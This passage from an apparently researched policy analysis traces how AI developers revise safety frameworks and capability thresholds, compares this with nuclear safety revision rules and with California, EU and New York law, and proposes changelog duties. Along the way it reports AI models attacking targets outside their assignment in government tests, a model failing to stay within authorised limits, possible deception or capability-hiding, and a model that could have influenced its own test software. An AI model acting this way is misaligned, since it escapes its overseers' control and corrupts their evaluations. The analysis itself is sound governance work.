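Anthropic explained that the five who gave the unwelcome answer had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up only with those five has the same effect as rechecking only the doses that come out too high.

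METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That record did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Outsiders know about the survey's weaknesses because METR saw unpublished material. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

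In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He adds that every other developer's system was worse. Anthropic also disclosed a weakness that outsiders could not easily have found. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, so a model with harmful aims could in principle have influenced its own results. The company found no sign of such aims.

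Anthropic did take on one obligation because of its uncertainty. It promised to write sabotage reports for frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2025) had written a trial version for Opus 4, before any model needed one. Because ASL-3 security was already in place, Anthropic could meet the main remaining requirement by writing these reports, without deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. The promise didn't cover Opus 4.5, which had just reached the limits, and Anthropic did only a preliminary audit for that model.

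When Anthropic restated this promise for Opus 4.6, it left out the word "frontier", and it recorded the correction in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Few changes to the frameworks themselves were disclosed as precisely.

### A new threshold and unpublished measurements

The higher threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers both a doubling of the pace of AI progress and a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR had objected that Anthropic, in its case for Opus 4.6, ruled out full automation but ignored the possibility of dramatic acceleration without it. Anthropic considered both possibilities in the Opus 5 system card.

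Anthropic's evidence against replacement was mainly its employees' daily experience with Opus 5, for which it gave no survey figures. To judge the pace of progress, it combined the model's scores on 40 benchmarks into an index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (uncertainty range 158.0 to 167.3), above the trend of models before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier, more capable Claude model. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had already accounted for the rise above the trend and saw no further acceleration, but called the evidence inconclusive. It also relied on internal estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, most of which it withheld for competitive reasons.

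In May 2025, Anthropic could point to tests that its model had failed. By July 2026, it was asking readers to trust both its staff's judgement and figures that readers couldn't see. Its conclusion may have been right, but by then more of the burden of proof fell on anyone who doubted it. If the second-hand claim about Anthropic's share filing is correct, the company now considers the threshold met.

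Replacing a test with a survey is like changing an input to a dose calculation, as the contractor at Los Alamos did with the respirable fraction while the guideline stayed at 25 rem. But the Board's staff could put the old value back into the formula and estimate how much higher the dose would be. An outsider who goes back to Anthropic's old tests can see that the model has passed the limits, but not how close it is to the threshold.

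### Safeguards against biological weapons, without proof of danger

Anthropic accepted the burden of proof when it assessed whether Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans, and the internet group averaged 25 per cent while the Opus 4 group averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much.

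Anthropic's own analysis had indicated that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, so Opus 4 was within the limit. But the result was close, and small groups give imprecise averages. If the internet group's true average had been 20 per cent, the factor would have been 3.15. Outside experts had also found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and switched them on. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*, the company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model with a factor of 1.70, did not need the safeguards.

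According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. Anthropic now takes this precaution by default. It treated Opus 5 as having reached the threshold because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way, and it kept the safeguards on. The burden of proof for this risk has shifted towards caution and stayed there, which outsiders can tell from the protections Anthropic says it applies.

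Anthropic has meanwhile narrowed the threshold's definition. The threshold, now called CB-1, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and counts only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The change makes no difference while Anthropic assumes that its capable models have crossed the threshold, but it could matter if the company ever argued that one had not.

Anthropic has also changed how it scores one of the tests, which measures whether a model can design pieces of viral DNA that get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. In 2025, Anthropic considered a model close to the threshold if it could evade one screening method and meet most of the criteria for a working design. For Opus 5, the lowest level of concern required success against at least one method for all ten viruses in the test. Opus 5 succeeded for seven, so it fell below that level, although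 it would apparently have counted as close under the 2025 rule.

### Novel weapons and comparison with the previous model

A higher threshold covers help with developing new kinds of weapons. In 2025 it applied to substantial help to a state weapons programme. A model crosses the current version, CB-2, if it lets a well-resourced team work from design to deployment without one of the world's few leading specialists. The new definition is broader because the team need not belong to a state, but it also requires the model to replace a rare expert. It is hard to say which version a model would reach sooner.

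The evidence that models are below this threshold has weakened. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was still far from it. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 led to better plans and fewer critical errors than earlier models, though the remaining errors would have made the plans fail. Anthropic called its conclusion less clear than it would have liked, partly because it lacked access to information about state weapons programmes. It expressed the same doubt about Opus 4.6.

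Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, reasoning that trials with people were unnecessary because Claude Mythos 5 was more capable. But on the automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. On an RNA sequence design task, Opus 5's average was above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists.

The two models differed mainly in a small experiment. Each had 24 hours and a hypothetical budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and produced 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. The result is relevant to how well a model sustains a long project, but three runs are very few, and a later version of Opus 5 might not have had the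 same problem.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in this area and so had not crossed the threshold. That inference depends on Mythos 5 also being below the threshold. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 was below it in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, while acknowledging that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If that judgement was wrong, comparing the next model with Mythos 5 carries the error forward.

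In 2025, Anthropic warned against relying on this kind of comparison. One of its biology tests had no clear passing score, so it could only compare Opus 4 with the previous model. It didn't treat the result as strong evidence because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. A year later, a comparison with another model was central to its decision. The burden of proof had moved away from the company. Outsiders can follow its reasoning but can't repeat the experiment.

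Anthropic has thus handled doubt about known weapons and doubt about novel ones in opposite ways, possibly because the consequences differed. It had ASL-3 safeguards ready when it applied them to Opus 4, whereas crossing a higher threshold risked a costly pause, which was the source of the pressure Karnofsky described. The February 2026 policy removed much of that consequence, but Anthropic may have kept the habit of looking for evidence that a model is below the threshold.

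### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity was a similar precaution. In late 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High, although OpenAI had not established that it had reached that level.

The rating led OpenAI to restrict how the model could be used. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and rerouted suspicious traffic to a model with weaker hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also withheld the full automated access that would let customers use the model at scale, and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals access to its more sensitive abilities.

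The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out another set of safeguards. It argued that under OpenAI's framework, a High cyber rating also requires protection against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card.

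Gallagher, whose organisation made the complaint, reports that thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording unambiguous. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. But Gallagher also reports that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. A cautious developer that can't measure a capability assumes the model has it, as Anthropic did with biological weapons. OpenAI assumed the opposite, so on this point it moved the burden of proof away from itself. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation only when it released the model, and no independent body existed to settle the disagreement beforehand.

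Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other developers. A week after xAI published its 50 per cent limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. Google may well have done so, but outsiders had no evidence beyond its statement.

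### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

In early August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cyber rating. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical more than three weeks before 1 September, when it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

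OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

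OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the rating with the most demanding consequences. A company trying to avoid its own rules would have had reason to stay at High. But the safeguards must still be good enough, and OpenAI also decides whether they are. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being told to in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports treating Astra as dangerous, but it doesn't measure how well the filters work when they are on.

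OpenAI was more cautious with its successor. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had dropped its plan for a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI dropped the release because it lacked evidence that the model would keep to its instructions, and did not require proof that the model would cause harm outside the laboratory.

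Outsiders learned of that decision from the press, which reported the reason but no test results. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so an unreleased model usually has none. Comparing successive cards therefore leaves out some of a developer's most cautious decisions.

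## Rules that govern revision of safety analyses and AI frameworks

Few of the reductions in caution described so far broke a rule. The contractor at Los Alamos sent its new inputs to the government for approval, and AI developers wrote provisions for revision into their own frameworks. The rules for making changes therefore partly determine whether conservatism can wear away unnoticed. Five features matter most: who approves a change, which earlier version they compare it with, whether anyone adds up past changes, what reason the author must give, and who can see the result.

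### The unreviewed safety question process

Department of Energy contractors can make some small changes at a nuclear facility without asking the department. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) describes how they decide which changes need approval. Staff screen each proposed change against the facility's documented safety analysis, which the department has approved. If the change stays within the bounds of that analysis, the contractor may go ahead. If it could make an accident more likely or more harmful, or make a new kind of accident possible, it raises an unreviewed safety question, and the contractor needs the department's approval first. A contractor that finds a possible error in the analysis must also declare it and put the facility in a safe condition.

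The contractor measures every change against the analysis that the department last approved, so a series of small changes should eventually reach the bounds of that analysis. In principle, this is a better baseline than the one in 10 CFR 50.59, under which a reactor operator measures each change against the plant as the last change left it.

Contractors applied the process unevenly because most of the detail was in guidance that they didn't have to follow. The guidance allowed hours or days, but not weeks, to decide whether a discovery showed a possible error. Some contractors took longer because they considered the information not yet mature. Others gave themselves a "grace period" to fix a problem without declaring it. During that period the facility operated outside its approved analysis, and the department might not know. Several approved procedures set no training requirements for the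 staff who did the screening.

A contractor that finds an error may operate under special restrictions until the next update of the analysis, but some of these temporary arrangements stayed in force for several years. Some contractors had also written rules that required them only to send the department a recovery plan if a safety system failed, and the plan did not need a completion date. The Board reported these faults but did not count them, so its findings cannot be used to estimate how often the process fails.

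### The dispute over annual approval

Contractors submitted an updated analysis every year for the department's approval. In August 2018 the department proposed to drop the approval requirement to save money and effort while keeping its oversight. Its deputy secretary had called the annual interval arbitrary and a problem for complex facilities, where a review could take several months and overlap with the contractor's next update. The department would still review an update if it had reason to believe that part of the analysis had changed substantially, and would still have to approve any change that had not gone through the screening process.

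The Board answered in Recommendation 2020-1 that the department had not worked out why the reviews took so long. When the department issued the original rule in 2001, it expected annual approval to take minimal effort if contractors had screened their changes properly. Long reviews might therefore be a symptom of poor screening or poor analyses, and dropping approval would hide that symptom. The Board asked the department to investigate the cause and keep annual approval in the meantime. It also asked that the rule require the department's reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of changes.

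Both sides had valid arguments. If a review takes nearly as long as the interval between updates, reviewers are always working on a document that the contractor is already replacing. But annual approval fixes the baseline for the next year's screening. Without it, a contractor could gradually come to judge new changes against its own earlier updates, as happens under 10 CFR 50.59.

The department also proposed to remove the definitions of its three hazard categories from the regulation. The categories reflect whether an accident could harm people off the site, elsewhere on the site or only near the facility, and they determine which safety requirements apply to the facility. The department could then change the definitions without inviting public comment. In December 2019 it denied that its proposals would erode safety and said they reflected seventeen years of experience. It declined to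 discuss most of the criticisms in public while still writing the rule.

### Periodic review against modern standards

Many countries also require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The operator compares the whole plant, including unchanged parts, with current standards and must fix any shortcomings it finds or justify leaving them. This should uncover old mistakes that annual reviews tend to miss. The United States does not require such reviews of its power reactors. The NRC has long maintained that its continuous oversight serves the same purpose.

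In France, a review led to physical improvements. The nuclear regulator used the fourth periodic review of the country's 32 oldest operating reactors to set conditions for running them beyond forty years. It took the safety objectives of the newest reactor design as a reference, and in 2021 it required EDF to make modifications such as better means of containing a molten core.

Japan also had periodic reviews before the Fukushima accident, but the International Atomic Energy Agency found that these reviews and the country's re-evaluation of natural hazards fell short of international practice. If a ten-yearly review does not reassess how high a tsunami could be, the old estimate stays in place under a more recent date.

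These reviews can also miss a loss of margin even when done well, because they compare a plant with today's standards, not with its own earlier safety case. A plant that once had far more margin than the standard requires and now has barely enough can pass both reviews. If the regulator relaxes the standard between reviews, as ONR proposed to do for some of its levels in 2026, the next review will use the relaxed standard.

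### Adding up the risk of successive changes

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, directly addresses cumulative risk. It applies when an operator uses a probabilistic analysis to support a change to its licence. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core.

| Increase in core damage frequency | What the guide provides |
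|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million per year | The NRC will normally consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year | The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year |
| More than 1 in 100,000 per year | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The operator must also show that enough safety margin and enough independent layers of protection remain, and must monitor the effects of the change. The guide recommends tracking past changes because small increases can accumulate. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year, and its operator makes twenty changes, each adding 0.9 in a million. Every change falls in the lowest band, but together they bring the total to 38 in a million, nearly double the original. If the operator keeps its risk model up to date, the total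 will show this increase. It can also reveal interactions between changes, since the model recalculates the risk for the whole plant each time.

The tracking is limited because guidance is not a legal requirement and many changes under 10 CFR 50.59 never reach the NRC as licence applications. A falling total also would not prove that the guide works, because operators refine their models, and a refined model can give a lower figure for an unchanged plant. To separate the effects of plant changes from those of model changes, an operator would have to run the original and current plants through the same model.

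### What California, the European Union and New York require

Governments have only recently begun to regulate revisions of AI safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

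SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change or set a minimum level of caution. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. The enacted text does not define "material modification", and it does not require a developer to keep the old version online, list the changes or compare the new text with anything other than the developer's own reasons.

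Under SB 53's 30-day period, an explanation can come too late to matter. If the law had covered Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the company could have waited until 13 June to explain the change, three weeks after it released the first model under that standard.

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company covered by the revision rule. A developer can be penalised for failing to follow its framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A justification that presented a weaker rule as a stronger one might count as such a statement. But the law penalises a developer for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing one, which gives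 a cautious company lawyer a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed terms on revision. According to Zhu, developers that sign it must assess their framework at least every twelve months, record how and why they changed it in a changelog, and give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

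The Code's changelog is mainly for the AI Office, because signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in July 2025 and then revised its framework three times without publishing any account of the changes, though it may have sent changelogs to the AI Office.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments the following March. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that the amendments replaced the original "safety and security protocol" with a framework like California's. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, reports that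 they also cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York therefore loosened the law before it applied to anyone, though the state disclosed the changes and gave consistency with California as a reason.

The amended act requires the same annual review and 30-day justification as SB 53. The main difference is that New York is creating an office to oversee developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services, which will house the office, can make whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It could perhaps use this power to define a material modification or to specify what a justification must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that both laws are likely targets for the federal government, which has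 directed its agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome.

| Rule | Who approves | Baseline for comparison | Are past changes added up? | Reason required | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed safety question process | The contractor, or the department if the change raises a question | Last approved analysis | Not required; the Board asked for it in 2020 | Written evaluation | The department and the Board |
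| Periodic safety review | Usually the regulator | Current standards | Indirectly, by reviewing the whole plant | Justification for remaining shortcomings | The regulator; often a public summary |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | NRC | Current plant and its risk model | Recommended | Risk calculation and engineering argument | NRC; much of the application is public |
| SB 53 | Nobody outside the company | None specified | No | Justification | The public, with redactions |
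| EU Code | Nobody before the change | Previous version, through the changelog | No | How and why the framework changed | The AI Office; a public summary if necessary |
| RAISE Act | Nobody outside the company | None specified | No | Justification | The public, with redactions |

The nuclear rules let an outsider refuse at least some changes, while the AI laws rely on public disclosure, which can work only if readers can tell what has changed.

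### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be. Anthropic wrote that the new law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew.

Two months later the company revised its voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, but SB 53 did not require this because the company had designated the other document as its legal framework. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing one. It also means that the law's revision rule may not cover a developer's most important promises.

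A commitment can also move between the two documents. Zhu found that Anthropic removed its plans for security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0. The compliance framework contains a more general statement about testing and independent review, but Anthropic's account of the revision does not connect the two, so its readers would not know that the commitment had moved or become less specific.

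The compliance framework has its own changelog with reasons for the changes, which goes further than SB 53 requires. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to fit its current understanding of threats and capabilities. The entry does not show whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not find out by comparing versions.

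Anthropic handles revisions of its voluntary policy better. It keeps every version online and has published marked-up copies for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, by far the largest revision since 2024. Marked-up copies can settle disputes. When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning an early promise about its next safety level, ASL-4. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, but that a marked-up copy linked from the page did discuss it.

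### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification, which explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed. The EU's changelog requirement is closer to Zhu's proposal, but a developer can arguably satisfy it with a line like Microsoft's about "adjusting" its update schedule.

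SB 53 has not visibly made developers' accounts of their revisions more complete. By Zhu's lenient measure, the share of changes that developers did not mention rose from 23 per cent before the law took effect to 35 per cent afterwards, and the strict measure also rose. The revisions are too few to show why. SB 53 did not cover the revision of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which contributed 86 of the 239 later changes, but the strict figure for the later revisions is 67 per cent with or without it. The law requires developers to give reasons for their changes, not to list them, so there was little cause to expect the share to fall.

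xAI's revision of 30 June 2026, in which it removed the numerical limit on dishonest answers, could test the duty to give reasons. Zhu found no published justification. However, the 30 days ran until the end of July, about when Zhu stopped collecting files, and it would be for the Attorney General to argue that the change was material.

A marked-up copy only partly meets Zhu's proposal. Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 showed all five material changes, but six of its fifteen blocks of edits were purely editorial. The shorter notes that Anthropic published with it left two of the five changes unclear or unmentioned, and Anthropic published nothing stating whether those two commitments had become stronger or weaker. A good list would have five entries, each stating whether the commitment became stronger or weaker and linking to the old and new wording.

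### Six versions with honest changelogs

Even a complete list of changes can fail to show a long decline if each version is compared only with the one before. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year. In its first framework, it promises that five outside organisations will each test every model for eight weeks before release, a total of 400 weeks of testing a year.

| Version | Change and stated reason | Testing per year | Against previous version | Against first version |
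|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 400 weeks | | |
| 2 | Four organisations, because two had duplicated each other's work | 320 weeks | −20% | −20% |
| 3 | Six weeks, because testers had found nearly every problem by then | 240 weeks | −25% | −40% |
| 4 | No tests for minor updates (two releases a year), which had raised no new concerns | 192 weeks | −20% | −52% |
| 5 | Three organisations, because few are qualified | 144 weeks | −25% | −64% |
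| 6 | Five weeks, because testing software has improved | 120 weeks | −17% | −70% |

The developer publishes every change within 30 days, states its direction and gives a relevant reason. It complies with SB 53 and with Zhu's proposal. No single revision removes more than a quarter of the testing, but together they remove 70 per cent, and nobody has had to argue that the remaining 30 per cent is enough.

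The reasons for the revisions also depend on one another. The third version was justified by the finding that testers found nearly every problem within six weeks, but four organisations were testing then. The fifth version undermines that justification by reducing the number to three, which may need longer. A reader who sees only the latest changelog has no reason to go back and check the earlier change.

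A developer could fix this by including in each changelog a comparison with the first version and a statement of whether the reasons for earlier reductions still hold. The first version may not be the right standard. Better software might make 120 weeks of testing as effective as 400 used to be, and Karnofsky thought that parts of Anthropic's original policy had been mistaken from the start. The comparison would only require the developer to justify the total reduction. Auditors need the comparison too because, as Zhu points out, someone who checks a company against its current text accepts every earlier silent change as part of the baseline.

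### Cost, deterrence and formal compliance

Listing changes takes relatively little work. The largest revision that Zhu traced contained 86 material changes, and its drafters presumably had a marked-up copy already. Deciding whether each change strengthens or weakens a rule would take more thought, since 54 of the changes in Zhu's study strengthened a rule in some respects and weakened it in others. A developer might also worry that a plaintiff or journalist would quote it calling its own rule "weaker". A regulator could reduce that worry by letting the developer label a change as mixed and explain it.

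A more serious objection is that a burdensome process can discourage good revisions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that the Department of Energy and its contractors had sometimes put off correcting known deficiencies until the next annual update. An AI developer that faces bad publicity for every loosened commitment might keep a useless test, or avoid making a specific promise that it may later have to change. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every edit, but a weaker one against a list that the developer can publish along with the change. Even with such a list, companies might make fewer and less precise commitments, and the rate of silent revision would fall because there was less to revise.

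It is harder to prevent companies from complying only in form. A company could publish a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite, with every line changed, or a list of eighty changes that gives a new email address the same prominence as the removal of a promise to pause. Zhu acknowledges this risk. Somebody with authority therefore has to read the lists and object to bad ones. The EU's AI Office is best placed to do this because it receives signatories' updates and can compare each one with both the first and latest versions it holds. New York's new oversight office could do the same if its rules require developers to file the old text with the new.
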